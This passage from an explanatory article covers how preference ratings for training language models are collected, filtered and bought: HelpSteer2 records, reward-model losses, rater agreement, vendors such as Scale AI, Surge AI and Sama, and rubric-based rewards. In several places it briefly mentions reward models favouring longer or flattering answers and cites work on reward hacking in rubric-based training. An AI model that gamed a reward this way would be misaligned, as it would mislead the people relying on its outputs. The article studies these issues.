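| Coherence | 4 | 3 |
| Complexity | 1 | 1 |
| Verbosity | 2 | 3 |

A high score for complexity or verbosity isn't good or bad in itself. Across HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so the correctness score adds little information to the helpfulness score, while verbosity is almost unrelated to helpfulness (0.06). *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes a use for the separate scores, which is testing whether a model can adapt to different target combinations of the five attributes.

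After scoring both responses, the rater compares them on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). The scale has no 0, because NVIDIA wanted raters to look for small differences instead of declaring a tie. A separate code, −100, means that neither response is valid. In the oxygen example the preference is −3, and the written reason is that Response 2 didn't follow the request for lowercase letters, contained factual errors about respiration and wasn't fluent.

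The instructions rank four criteria: following the prompt's instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. If the responses are otherwise tied, the rater should prefer the shorter one. "Slightly better" is allowed only if the responses are equally correct and follow the prompt equally well, and "much better" is the right choice if one response is correct and the other isn't. A −3 therefore reflects the kind of fault the rater found as much as the strength of the preference.

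### From the record to a training example

A regression reward model learns to predict the scores themselves. Each response is a separate training example, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded scores. For example, if the recorded helpfulness scores for Responses 1 and 2 are 4 and 1, and the model predicts 3 and 2, each prediction has a loss of 1.

For a Bradley–Terry reward model, the record becomes a single example in which Response 1 is "chosen" and Response 2 is "rejected". The loss depends only on the difference between the two predicted scores, so predictions of 13 and 12 give the same loss as 3 and 2, which is 0.31. The regression losses for 13 and 12 would jump to 81 and 121. A regression score can therefore be interpreted on its own (4 is perfectly helpful), and a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. A developer can't do this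 with the best model in the HelpSteer2-Preference experiment, a Bradley–Terry model whose scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7.

A function in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* labels the responses "chosen" and "rejected" by checking only whether the stored preference is negative or positive, so −1 and −3 produce identical examples. If the preference is 0, which can happen after averaging, the function logs a warning and uses Response 1 as both the chosen and the rejected response. The model learns nothing from such a pair because the gap between the two responses is always 0.

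Meta had tried to preserve the strength of each preference by subtracting a margin from the gap. Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss by the strength $m$ instead:

$$\text{loss} = -m \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

This has the same effect as including a "much better" comparison three times in the data. The table shows the losses for such a comparison, with $m = 3$.

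| Predicted gap | Ordinary loss | Loss with margin | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

With a margin, the loss is still substantial for a pair that the model already orders correctly by 3 points, while the scaled loss is small for that pair and largest for pairs the model gets badly wrong. Scaling can also avoid the distortion that margins cause. If all raters report the same strength, scaling multiplies every loss equally, so the best-fitting gap doesn't change.

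### Ratings against comparisons

Developers had disagreed about whether absolute ratings or comparisons train better reward models, and no public dataset had both for the same responses. Converting ratings into comparisons wasn't a fair test, because raters can prefer one of two responses with equal scores. In HelpSteer2, raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

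Wang and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of reward model from the same starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, on judgments of the same responses. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks, each with a better and a worse response.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, direction only | 91.5 |
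| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch differ by 0.3 points, or roughly nine tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the raters recorded, including the strength of their preferences. They raised accuracy slightly, to 93.7%, by training a model first to predict helpfulness and then on the comparisons. Extrapolation, which pushes the model's parameters further in the direction they moved during the second stage, added another 0.4 points. In October 2024 the resulting model ranked first among more than 140 reward models.

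The two datasets were closely but not perfectly matched. The regression models learned from the whole HelpSteer2 training set, about 10,100 pairs of responses, and the Bradley–Terry models from the 6,766 pairs left after NVIDIA removed ties and pairs on which raters disagreed widely. Raters had also scored both responses just before comparing them, which probably made the comparisons more like the ratings than they would have been in a separate task. The researchers picked the version of each model that did best on RewardBench itself, so all the scores are somewhat inflated. None of this clearly favors either format, but it makes a difference of 0.3 points even less meaningful.

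The written reasons did not help as training data. Wang and colleagues trained another model to write a reason before naming the better response, and it scored 88.1%. A version that named the better response without giving a reason scored 90.0%. They caution that the dataset was small and the reasons had no fixed structure.

RLHF with the combined reward model raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, from 55.7 to 85.0. This training used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. Training with PPO and the same reward model raised the score to only 58.6. An AI judge produced these scores, and the REINFORCE model's responses were 27% longer on another benchmark, so the gain may not all come from better responses.

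### How the 94.1 compares with newer models

By May 2025, top reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench, and Wang and colleagues no longer considered it a useful test. Some of its "better" responses were those that GPT-4 had preferred, and in its mathematics tasks the right and wrong answers were formatted differently.

The evaluation switched from RewardBench to RM-Bench, where the worse response is a good response with an error inserted, sometimes by changing a single word. The model that had scored 94.1 on RewardBench got 70.7% on RM-Bench. In the hardest third of the comparisons, where the wrong response is longer or has more formatting than the right one, it got 48.0%, slightly worse than guessing.

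A Bradley–Terry model trained on the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference reached 82.4% on RM-Bench. The new data accounts for only part of the improvement, since training the same newer starting model on the older HelpSteer2-Preference comparisons gave 77.3%. Generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score, reached 85.5% when the researchers averaged 32 attempts, but even one attempt takes over 100 times as much computation as a Bradley–Terry score. NVIDIA has since released a much larger generative model, Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603, which appears on the Hugging Face page for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), so the 2025 scores don't show the best performance available now.

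### What happens to disagreement

NVIDIA produces one preference per item by averaging the three judgments closest to each other and rounding to the nearest whole number. It drops the item if those three span more than 2 points.

Suppose five raters give −3, −3, −2, 2 and 3. The closest three ratings are −3, −3 and −2, and their average rounds to −3. The dataset records a strong preference for Response 1, although two of the five raters preferred Response 2. If four raters give −3, −1, 2 and 3, their ratings are too far apart, and the dataset omits the item.

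NVIDIA measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes disagreements by the square of their size. The raw HelpSteer2 comparisons had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the closest three judgments and dropping the widest disagreements raised it to 0.843, and removing the 22% of items that averaged 0 raised it to 0.878. The two higher figures describe only the filtered data, so they aren't evidence that people usually agree about which response is better.

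Filtering makes sense if most disagreement comes from mistakes, and a reward model probably learns more easily from the filtered ratings. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters may also disagree because of personal preferences, and the filter treats both causes alike. The dataset excludes about half of all HelpSteer2 annotations. Anyone who works only with the filtered scores can't estimate how often raters disagreed or tell whether the filter removed some people's judgments more than others'.

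### What else the record leaves out

The fields NVIDIA describes don't include a rater identifier, so outsiders can't tell whether unusual ratings come from a minority who consistently disagree or from scattered mistakes. They also can't see whether a few people did most of the rating, as happened at first at Anthropic.

The choice of vendor may affect the ratings. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's raters most often called one response "better", while Translated's raters gave many more weak preferences. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters to judge more decisively, but the multilingual prompts that Translated's raters judged were also older and possibly easier. The two explanations would be easy to separate if both vendors had judged some of the same items.

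The missing name of the model that wrote each response matters for similar reasons. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of cases and Response 1 in 36.5%. They may have favored whichever response they read last, or stronger models may have written Response 2 more often. An outsider who had the models' names could check by comparing cases where the same two models appeared in opposite orders.

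Without the time each rating took, nobody can test whether hurried raters are more easily impressed by length or formatting. The lack of instructions in each record is a smaller gap because NVIDIA published its guidelines. But NVIDIA clarified them while raters were working on HelpSteer2, for example on whether coherence should take earlier turns of a conversation into account. Unless each record has a date or a version number for the instructions, nobody can tell whether a shift in coherence scores came from the clarification or from the responses.

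### Checking the raters

Platforms use several methods to detect careless work, and each can also penalize careful raters.

A known-answer item is a comparison whose correct result the platform has already decided, mixed in with the ordinary ones. If a rater must get at least 16 of 20 right, someone who guesses will pass 0.6% of the time, and someone who is right 90% of the time will pass 96% of the time. The test works well for factual errors but badly for taste, because if the "correct" response is just the one that 73% of people prefer, a sincere rater with typical preferences has only about a one in three chance of passing.

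A repeated item avoids that problem by comparing a rater's answers with their own earlier ones. The platform shows the same pair again later, preferably with the responses in the opposite order. If the order is reversed and a rater picks the response shown first both times, they have contradicted themselves, and a pattern of such contradictions reveals a bias toward one position. The method can't detect a rater who is consistently wrong, and raters may remember the pair.

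Timing checks find judgments made too quickly for the rater to have read the responses. Two HelpSteer2 responses together average about 500 words, which take around two minutes to read, so a choice after ten seconds is suspicious. A slow choice is little evidence of careful reading, because the rater may have been away from the screen.

Requiring raters to give reasons for their ratings makes it harder for them to click at random. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the reasons averaged about four sentences, and 98% mentioned both responses. An AI model classified 61% of the reasons as discussing correctness and only 1.4% as discussing whether a response matched the user's views or style. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that raters focused on substance. It may be, but raters who are swayed by flattery may not notice it and are unlikely to write it down. Raters can also use a chatbot to write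 their reasons. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA encouraged raters to check facts online but banned them from using language models.

At least two people reviewed every HelpSteer2 annotation, and Scale AI removed the work of raters whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. But careful raters can also disagree, as Anthropic had found with its raters on difficult topics.

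### PrivacyAlign: judge first, then see the AI's analysis

An AI analysis can help raters notice details in long responses, but it can also influence their judgment. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, addressed this by having two groups score search answers at RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. One group worked without help, while the other saw an AI evaluator's reasoning and citations. Senior experts decided where the groups' scores conflicted.

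*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) instead collects both individual ratings and a comparison from each rater. The dataset covers AI agents that can read a user's email, calendar and documents and may reveal too much when they write to someone. The rater reads a short story, the user's instruction and two messages or other actions the agent might take. For each action, the rater marks whether it leaks sensitive information and whether it omits something the task needs, then chooses the better one and explains why.

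The rater sees an AI-written analysis only after submitting these answers. It lists the information in each response and identifies what appears in only one of them, without judging whether sharing it was appropriate. The rater can then revise the answers to correct an oversight. Because the analysis could influence the revision but not the first answers, a platform that uses this method should store both versions.

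The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. Each rater read the guidelines, did a practice example and then judged six items. The interface required a minimum length for explanations and warned raters about contradictory answers. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, checked every explanation for vagueness and other signs of low quality. The researchers themselves reviewed raters with many flagged explanations and deleted all of a rater's work if they confirmed the problem. They also removed clearly rushed judgments. The final dataset has 3,516 annotations of 1,350 items from 599 people.

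Raters agreed on the better response 78.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.606. They agreed on omissions 75.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.120 because they marked just 16.5% of responses as omitting something. Two people marking responses at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time, mostly by both answering "no", so 75.8% is barely better than chance. Omissions were also hard to judge because raters couldn't see the emails and documents available to the agent. They could often notice that something was missing only if the other response included it.

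Tamber and colleagues used written reasons more effectively than the HelpSteer2-Preference experiment, which trained a reward model to write them. They gave an AI judge the human labels and explanations for two responses to a prompt and had it compare new responses to the same prompt. Training a small model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, with this judge raised the share of its responses that neither leaked nor omitted anything from 19.1% to 32.6%. Training it with a reward model that had learned from the preferences and leak labels, without the explanations, raised the share to 26.1%. The difference can't be attributed to the explanations alone, because the judge also saw human labels for the same prompt, which the reward model did not.

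## Scale AI, Surge AI and Sama: how ratings are bought and who does the work

Many AI developers buy ratings from data vendors, which recruit and supervise the raters and deliver their judgments. Scale AI and Surge AI are among the largest vendors. Sama is often mentioned alongside them because its employees in Kenya worked for OpenAI and Meta. Those employees are best known for labeling and removing harmful content, which is different work from comparing a model's responses.

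### A six-week contract

In his textbook, Lambert describes how a developer buys preference data, using the example of a fairly small contract of about $500,000 with deliveries over six weeks.

The developer first has to find a vendor that will take the job. When demand is high, vendors can't organize enough suitable raters for everyone, and Lambert says they favor customers with large budgets or famous names, so a new company may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer.

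Default contract terms often prohibit the buyer from openly releasing what it makes with the data, which helps explain why so little preference data is public. NVIDIA published the HelpSteer2 ratings that Scale AI's raters produced, so it presumably negotiated different terms. Lambert also reports that some vendors did not deliver what they promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action, and that others advertised customers they had never worked for.

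The buyer and vendor then agree on instructions for the raters, usually a long document that covers priorities and difficult cases. They also set a schedule. Raters who can judge mathematics or code are in such demand that the buyer must book them weeks ahead, and vendors schedule their workers much as AI labs schedule computing time.

Once work starts, the ratings arrive in weekly batches. The buyer uses the early weeks for calibration, reading the first comparisons to find where raters have misunderstood the task. If raters keep choosing the longer of two equally correct explanations, for example, the buyer might add a rule that the shorter one wins. Lambert expects buyers to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

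Discarding ratings raises the price of each one kept. Suppose the $500,000 buys six batches of 1,000 comparisons, at about $83 each. If the developer discards half of the first two batches and a tenth of the other four, it keeps 4,600 comparisons, for about $109 each. These figures are hypothetical, but a single expert annotation could cost as much as $100 in 2025, according to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of purchased data never gets into a final model, and he treats this as a normal cost of the work.

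### Why late ratings lose value

On-policy ratings go out of date as the model changes, which makes a contract for them unusually sensitive to delay.

Suppose the developer finds in week three that its training software can't read the vendor's files, and needs two weeks to fix it. Meanwhile, the raters deliver another 2,000 comparisons, a third of the contract, using responses from a model that the developer had meant to replace by then. The developer also can't test whether the earlier batches helped, so any fault in the instructions affects two more weeks of ratings. The developer may not be able to postpone the deliveries, because the vendor has scheduled the raters for that period and may have promised them to someone else afterwards.

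Lambert therefore says that a buyer should have its training software, tests and plans for the data ready before the first delivery. A first-time team may not manage this, and can end up paying for ratings of responses from models it has little confidence in.

Example answers written by people don't go out of date in the same way. A developer trains the model to imitate them directly, so what the model would have written when the vendor collected the answers matters much less.

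### Scale AI and Meta's investment

Scale AI began in 2016 by labeling images for self-driving cars. It later built two websites for its workers, Remotasks for images and Outlier for language models. Jason Droege, then its interim chief executive, said in TBPN Digest's *Scale AI interim CEO Jason Droege* (2025) that it had hundreds of thousands of contributors, of whom about 60% had at least a bachelor's degree and 15% had a PhD. Those figures describe the whole network, so a buyer would still need to ask who judged its own data.

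In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI laboratory. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had paid Scale about $150 million in 2024, 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to pay about $200 million in 2025. Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI were also pulling back.

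Rival labs had good reason to care who owned the vendor. To produce on-policy ratings, a vendor's workers often use a model months before the public does, and their instructions describe how the developer wants it to behave. Even a sudden order for 10,000 comparisons of legal advice suggests that the developer is unhappy with its model's legal advice or plans to sell the model to lawyers. Reuters' sources at competing companies feared that Meta could learn their research priorities and plans through the vendor.

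Scale replied that it protects customers' data. A few months later its chief financial officer, Dennis Cinelli, told CNBC that the company was "not captive to Meta" (*Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky*, 2025), and a spokesperson had said that Meta's stake carried no voting power. But when Scale AI (2026) announced a new chief executive in July 2026, it still listed Wang as chairman of its board, although he had gone to work for Meta. None of these sources reports that Meta obtained a rival's data through Scale, but a customer deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model still has to consider that possibility.

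It is less clear which customers left because of the Meta deal. OpenAI told Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, that it had started winding down its work with Scale before the deal because it needed more specialized data, and that Scale supplied only a small fraction of its data. Google had also been looking for other vendors for more than a year, though Reuters' sources said the deal prompted it to try to end all its key contracts with Scale. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, says that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI all ended their contracts. Cinelli told CNBC in November 2025 that Scale was still working with all its customers, but he wouldn't discuss particular ones, and Scale's website no longer listed OpenAI, Google or xAI.

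Scale's revenue in 2025 was just under $1 billion, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026), so it grew by up to 15% in the year of the deal despite the losses. But that total combines its data business with one that builds AI applications for companies and governments. Scale expects the applications business to overtake the data business by early 2028, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, in July 2025. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it cut dozens more in December 2026 from the team that serves AI labs. Scale said it was still investing in that business and was restructuring the team to suit its customers' current needs.

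### Work that can stop without warning

Google could consider leaving quickly because data-labeling contracts are structured to allow a fast exit, according to Reuters' sources. Contrary Research adds that most large labs already buy from several vendors at once. Vendors protect themselves by treating most raters as independent contractors and paying them only when there is work. When a lab moves a project, the vendor loses revenue but also stops paying for labor, while the raters lose income with nothing to offset it.

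Raters can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their work. The news site Rest of World reported in March 2024 that Remotasks had stopped operating in Kenya and shut out workers in other countries with little explanation. Workers who had spent months building a good record on the site couldn't take it elsewhere.

Former workers brought at least three lawsuits against Scale in December 2024 and January 2025. In two, they accused it of underpaying workers and misclassifying them as contractors. In the third, they said it had exposed workers to disturbing material without adequate safeguards. Scale said it would defend itself against what it called inaccurate claims about its business model. TechCrunch reported in May 2025 that the US Department of Labor had dropped a separate investigation into whether Scale complied with wage law.

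Whether raters are employees or contractors matters to the whole industry because US employers generally owe a minimum wage and overtime pay to employees but not to genuine contractors. Vendors emphasize that raters choose their own hours, while workers who sue tend to point to how closely the vendor controls the work through compulsory training, time limits and constant monitoring. Both descriptions can be true of the same job, so courts have to look at the details.

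### Surge AI and the price of quality

Edwin Chen founded Surge AI in 2020 after working on content moderation and recommendation systems at Twitter, Google and Facebook, where he had repeatedly struggled to get good labels. He funded the company with his own savings and took no outside investment. Contrary Research reports that OpenAI became a customer in 2021 and Anthropic in 2022, and that Google, Meta and Microsoft have also bought from Surge. Surge's raters compare responses for RLHF and explain each choice.

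Surge recruits through a subsidiary called DataAnnotation. Applicants take tests that resemble the real work, and those who pass are monitored through hidden quizzes, human review and automated checks. More than a million people in 50 countries have joined. In August 2026, DataAnnotation advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance. Contrary Research estimates that rivals that recruit in poorer countries typically pay about $5 an hour.

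Raters' incomes depend on how many hours of work they get as well as the advertised rate. A rater on $40 an hour who gets 30 hours of work one week and none for the next three averages $300 a week. Because raters are contractors, they also go without paid leave and most other employment protections.

Surge charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as its competitors and argues that bad labels are more expensive in the end. Its preferred evidence is its 2022 review of GoEmotions, a Google dataset of Reddit comments labeled by emotion. Workers in India had labeled the comments. Surge had people familiar with American internet culture check the labels and judged 30% of them severely wrong. For example, a comment that sarcastically praised cold McDonald's had been labeled "love".

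The example's point about context is fair and applies to preference ratings too, since a rater who misses a joke in the prompt can't tell which response handled it better. But Surge was checking another supplier's work while selling a replacement, and labeling emotions isn't the same task as comparing a chatbot's answers. In a better test, several vendors would judge the same pairs of responses, researchers would train a separate reward model on each vendor's ratings, and evaluators would compare the results without knowing which vendor's ratings were used. Meta had noticed differences between vendors while building Llama 2 but published no test of this kind.

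Customers' behavior gives mixed evidence on whether Surge's labels are worth their price. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. Large companies would be unlikely to pay that much if they could get equally good labels for less elsewhere. But the AI company Cohere moved the work in-house in 2023 despite reporting big improvements from Surge's data, and OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025 while continuing to buy from other vendors. Chen also criticizes public voting sites for rewarding formatting and emojis over accuracy, a criticism that favors the paid, careful rating he sells.

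Surge's last published figures are for 2024, when it had revenue of $1.2 billion and about 250 staff, not counting the raters. Scale earned less that year with about four times as many staff. Forbes estimated Surge's value at $24 billion in September 2025, but the company had not announced any sale of shares by August 2026. By then its main product had changed from preference ratings to reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where AI agents practice tasks and receive automatic scores.

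### Secrecy about the client

DataAnnotation's website doesn't mention Surge. In 2023 Surge declined to say whether it owned the site and said its clients required confidentiality. Chen later gave another reason, that the company had been too busy to discuss its work publicly.

Platforms should normally hide the models' names, because raters who know that one response came from Claude and the other from Gemini may be influenced by their opinion of the companies. But hiding the name of the company that pays the raters does not improve the comparison, and it makes it harder for raters to find out who is responsible when they have a complaint.

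Confidentiality is also hard to maintain with so many people. In July 2025, two documents written for Surge's raters leaked. One gave guidelines on how chatbots should handle subjects such as medical advice, sexual content and violence. The other listed websites that raters should use or avoid when working on Anthropic's Claude. Contrary Research says the leaks raised concerns among clients, including Anthropic. They also gave outsiders a rare look at the instructions behind a current model. OpenAI had published similar instructions for InstructGPT.

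A vendor that is independent of any one AI lab can still work for competing labs. The six leading Chinese labs together spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, and Surge is one of the suppliers. A lab that left Scale to keep its plans away from Meta may therefore share its new vendor with several other competitors. It then relies on the vendor's promise to keep projects separate and on the vendor's interest in not losing all its customers at once.

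In May 2025 a worker's lawyers filed a class action against Surge in San Francisco, accusing it of classifying employees as contractors to avoid paying for benefits. They called this "wage theft on a massive scale" and also named Chen as a defendant. Surge said the case was "without merit" and was still contesting it when Contrary Research described the suit in 2026.

### Sama's work in Kenya

Sama, formerly Samasource, was based in San Francisco and had a large office in Nairobi. It presented its digital work as a way out of poverty. Unlike the raters on Outlier or DataAnnotation, the people who did its best-known work were employees who worked shifts in an office.

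That work belongs in this history mainly because people often confuse it with preference rating. The table separates three jobs that vendors may all advertise as AI training or data work.

| Job | What the worker sees | What the worker records | What the company does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | A post on a social network | Whether it breaks the rules | Removes the post or leaves it up |
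| Content labeling | A passage of text or an image | A category, such as violence or hate speech | Trains a filter to recognize similar material |
| Preference rating | Two responses to one prompt | Which response is better | Trains a reward model or the language model itself |

Sama labeled content for OpenAI. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in January 2023 that OpenAI had signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers read descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech and sorted them into categories. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector for toxic text, which later became part of ChatGPT's safety systems. A different group of contractors made the comparisons used to train InstructGPT.

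OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, of which the workers took home $1.32 to $2, or 11% to 16%. Sama replied that the fee also had to cover offices, benefits and managers, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax. Workers described reading up to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. Sama ended the arrangement in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate OpenAI project that involved collecting violent and sexual images. Some workers moved to lower-paid projects and others lost their jobs.

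Sama provided Meta with most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa, as *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes. A former moderator, Daniel Motaung, sued Meta and Sama in 2022 over working conditions. Sama stopped moderating for Meta in early 2023, and more than 180 moderators then sued over losing their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it didn't operate in Kenya and hadn't employed the moderators. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and let the cases continue, without deciding whether the claims were justified.

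More claims followed, including one in which 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, an average of 120 million each, for trauma and exploitation (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). One accuses Meta and Sama's Kenyan company of intimidation and of dismissing people who didn't comply. The wider dispute over who should be responsible for the moderators' mental health was continuing in November 2026 (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

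By then Sama was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to its creditors that cited the lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). The liquidation makes the ruling on Meta more important to the moderators, because Sama may have little left to pay them with.

Sama had long defended its model by saying that its workers' incomes had quadrupled after four years. It also said it wanted workers to move on within two. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, asks whether incomes really rose that much. Even if they did, someone who left after two years would have spent half of the four-year period working elsewhere, so the increase would be weak evidence of what Sama itself paid.

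Kenya remains a center for data work without Sama. Workers there have formed the Data Labelers Association to campaign for better conditions, and *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes them as still underpaid for training and moderating AI systems. The case for raising their pay doesn't depend on whether it would improve the data, though it might. Raters who earn a fixed amount for each comparison lose money by checking facts, and those who fear losing their accounts have a reason to give the answer the reviewer expects.

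### Raters who use chatbots

The same pressure gives raters a reason to hand the task to a chatbot. A rater who pastes two long responses into a chatbot and copies its answer can finish in seconds, and the vendor then sells the result as a human judgment.

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure how often workers used language models to do their tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where Anthropic had found most of its first raters. They asked workers to summarize medical abstracts, recorded their keystrokes and ran the summaries through a classifier trained to recognize ChatGPT's writing. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

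A follow-up later that year, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put language model use at around 30% when workers summarizing text had no instructions about chatbots. Asking workers not to use one and making it less convenient, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. The summaries written with a language model were good but similar to one another. Workers who were asked not to use one left more of the essential information out of their summaries.

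Both experiments involved writing, where a chatbot saves much more effort than it does on comparisons that end with one click. The percentages therefore can't be applied directly to them. They are more relevant to the written reasons that many platforms now require, since a chatbot can produce a convincing reason for choosing either response.

The main problem for the buyer is that it pays for human judgments and gets some AI judgments instead. Developers already use AI judgments on purpose, and they can get them from a model of their choice for a tiny fraction of the price of a human rating. If a third of the raters secretly use chatbots, the developer doesn't know which ratings came from AI. It may also overestimate how well raters agree, because two people who consult the same chatbot tend to give the same answer. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn the chatbot's preferences,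 including any bias toward long or flattering answers, and the developer would have no separate human data to reveal the error.

Banning raters from using chatbots, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference, is a sensible start, but the follow-up experiment suggests that a request alone won't stop everyone. Test questions with known answers don't help much, since a good chatbot will answer them correctly. A platform can record keystrokes, but that adds to the monitoring raters already complain about. Paying raters for enough time to read both responses would at least remove part of the motive for using a chatbot.

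### What AI companies disclose about their raters

The documents that AI companies publish with their models contain little about how ratings are bought or who does the work. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' training and safety tests, Anthropic said it uses data work platforms to find people for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It said it works only with platforms that share its commitment to fair pay and safe working practices. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 mentions information from "human trainers" in a general list of data sources. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes human preference data in a similar list.

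Anthropic's statement is the most informative of the three because it commits the company to a standard. But the card doesn't say which vendors Anthropic used, where the raters lived or what they earned, so an outsider can't check the commitment. All three companies have since released newer models. In July 2026, Anthropic cited two of Surge's public benchmarks in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI cited one when it released GPT-5.6. Surge's benchmarks are therefore used to evaluate models from companies that have also been its customers.

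OpenAI was much more open about InstructGPT's raters in 2022, disclosing facts including their number, suppliers and nationalities. Developers could publish the same facts about a current model's raters with little effort and without revealing any prompts. Confidentiality agreements with vendors may prevent this, but as the customers, developers could ask for different terms.

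## Mercor: experts who write grading criteria

Mercor is a San Francisco data vendor whose contractors include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers. Some of them judge models' answers, much as raters at Scale and Surge do. Others write tasks for models and rubrics for grading the results. Demand for rubrics has grown because language models can use them to do the grading.

### Writing down the reasons

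When a lawyer compares responses, they pick the better one without explaining why, so a reward model needs thousands of comparisons to estimate what lawyers care about. A lawyer writing a rubric states those criteria directly, and an AI judge can check any number of responses against them. Unlike on-policy comparisons, the rubric also stays usable as the model changes.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 units, but doctors start with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. A rater without medical training could easily prefer a neat answer that stops at 780. The rubric gives credit for the formula and separate credit for recommending the smaller first dose.

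Such a rubric covers only one prompt, whereas a reward model can score responses to questions that nobody has rated. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic list for every prompt, with items such as "response is concise", but it worked worse than rubrics written for each prompt, so developers need a great many rubrics.

### A worked example

Suppose a user in the United States asks, "My contract calls me an independent contractor. Can I still claim overtime?" A lawyer writes three criteria, the last of which penalizes a serious legal error. An AI judge then marks two answers.

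| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the contract's wording doesn't decide whether someone is an employee | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that courts consider how far the company controls the work | 3 | No | Yes |
| Claims that signing the contract gave up any right to overtime | −4 | No | Yes |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for turning such marks into a reward between 0 and 1. With $w_k$ as the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ as 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no", it is

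$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

A response earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets, plus the size of each penalty it avoids. Answer A gets 5 + 0 + 4 = 9 points out of 12, a reward of 0.75. Answer B gets 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 points, a reward of 0.67. Without the penalty, B would win by 8 points to 5, even though B could persuade someone to abandon a valid claim.

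The rewards are then used for reinforcement learning, without a reward model fitted to human choices. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to one prompt (16 in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments), and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If A and B were the whole group, the average reward would be 0.71, so training would favor A.

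Gunjal and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall grade from 1 to 10. It did somewhat better than adding up fixed weights, but with a single grade, a developer can't see exactly where a response lost points.

### Do rubrics train better models than comparisons?

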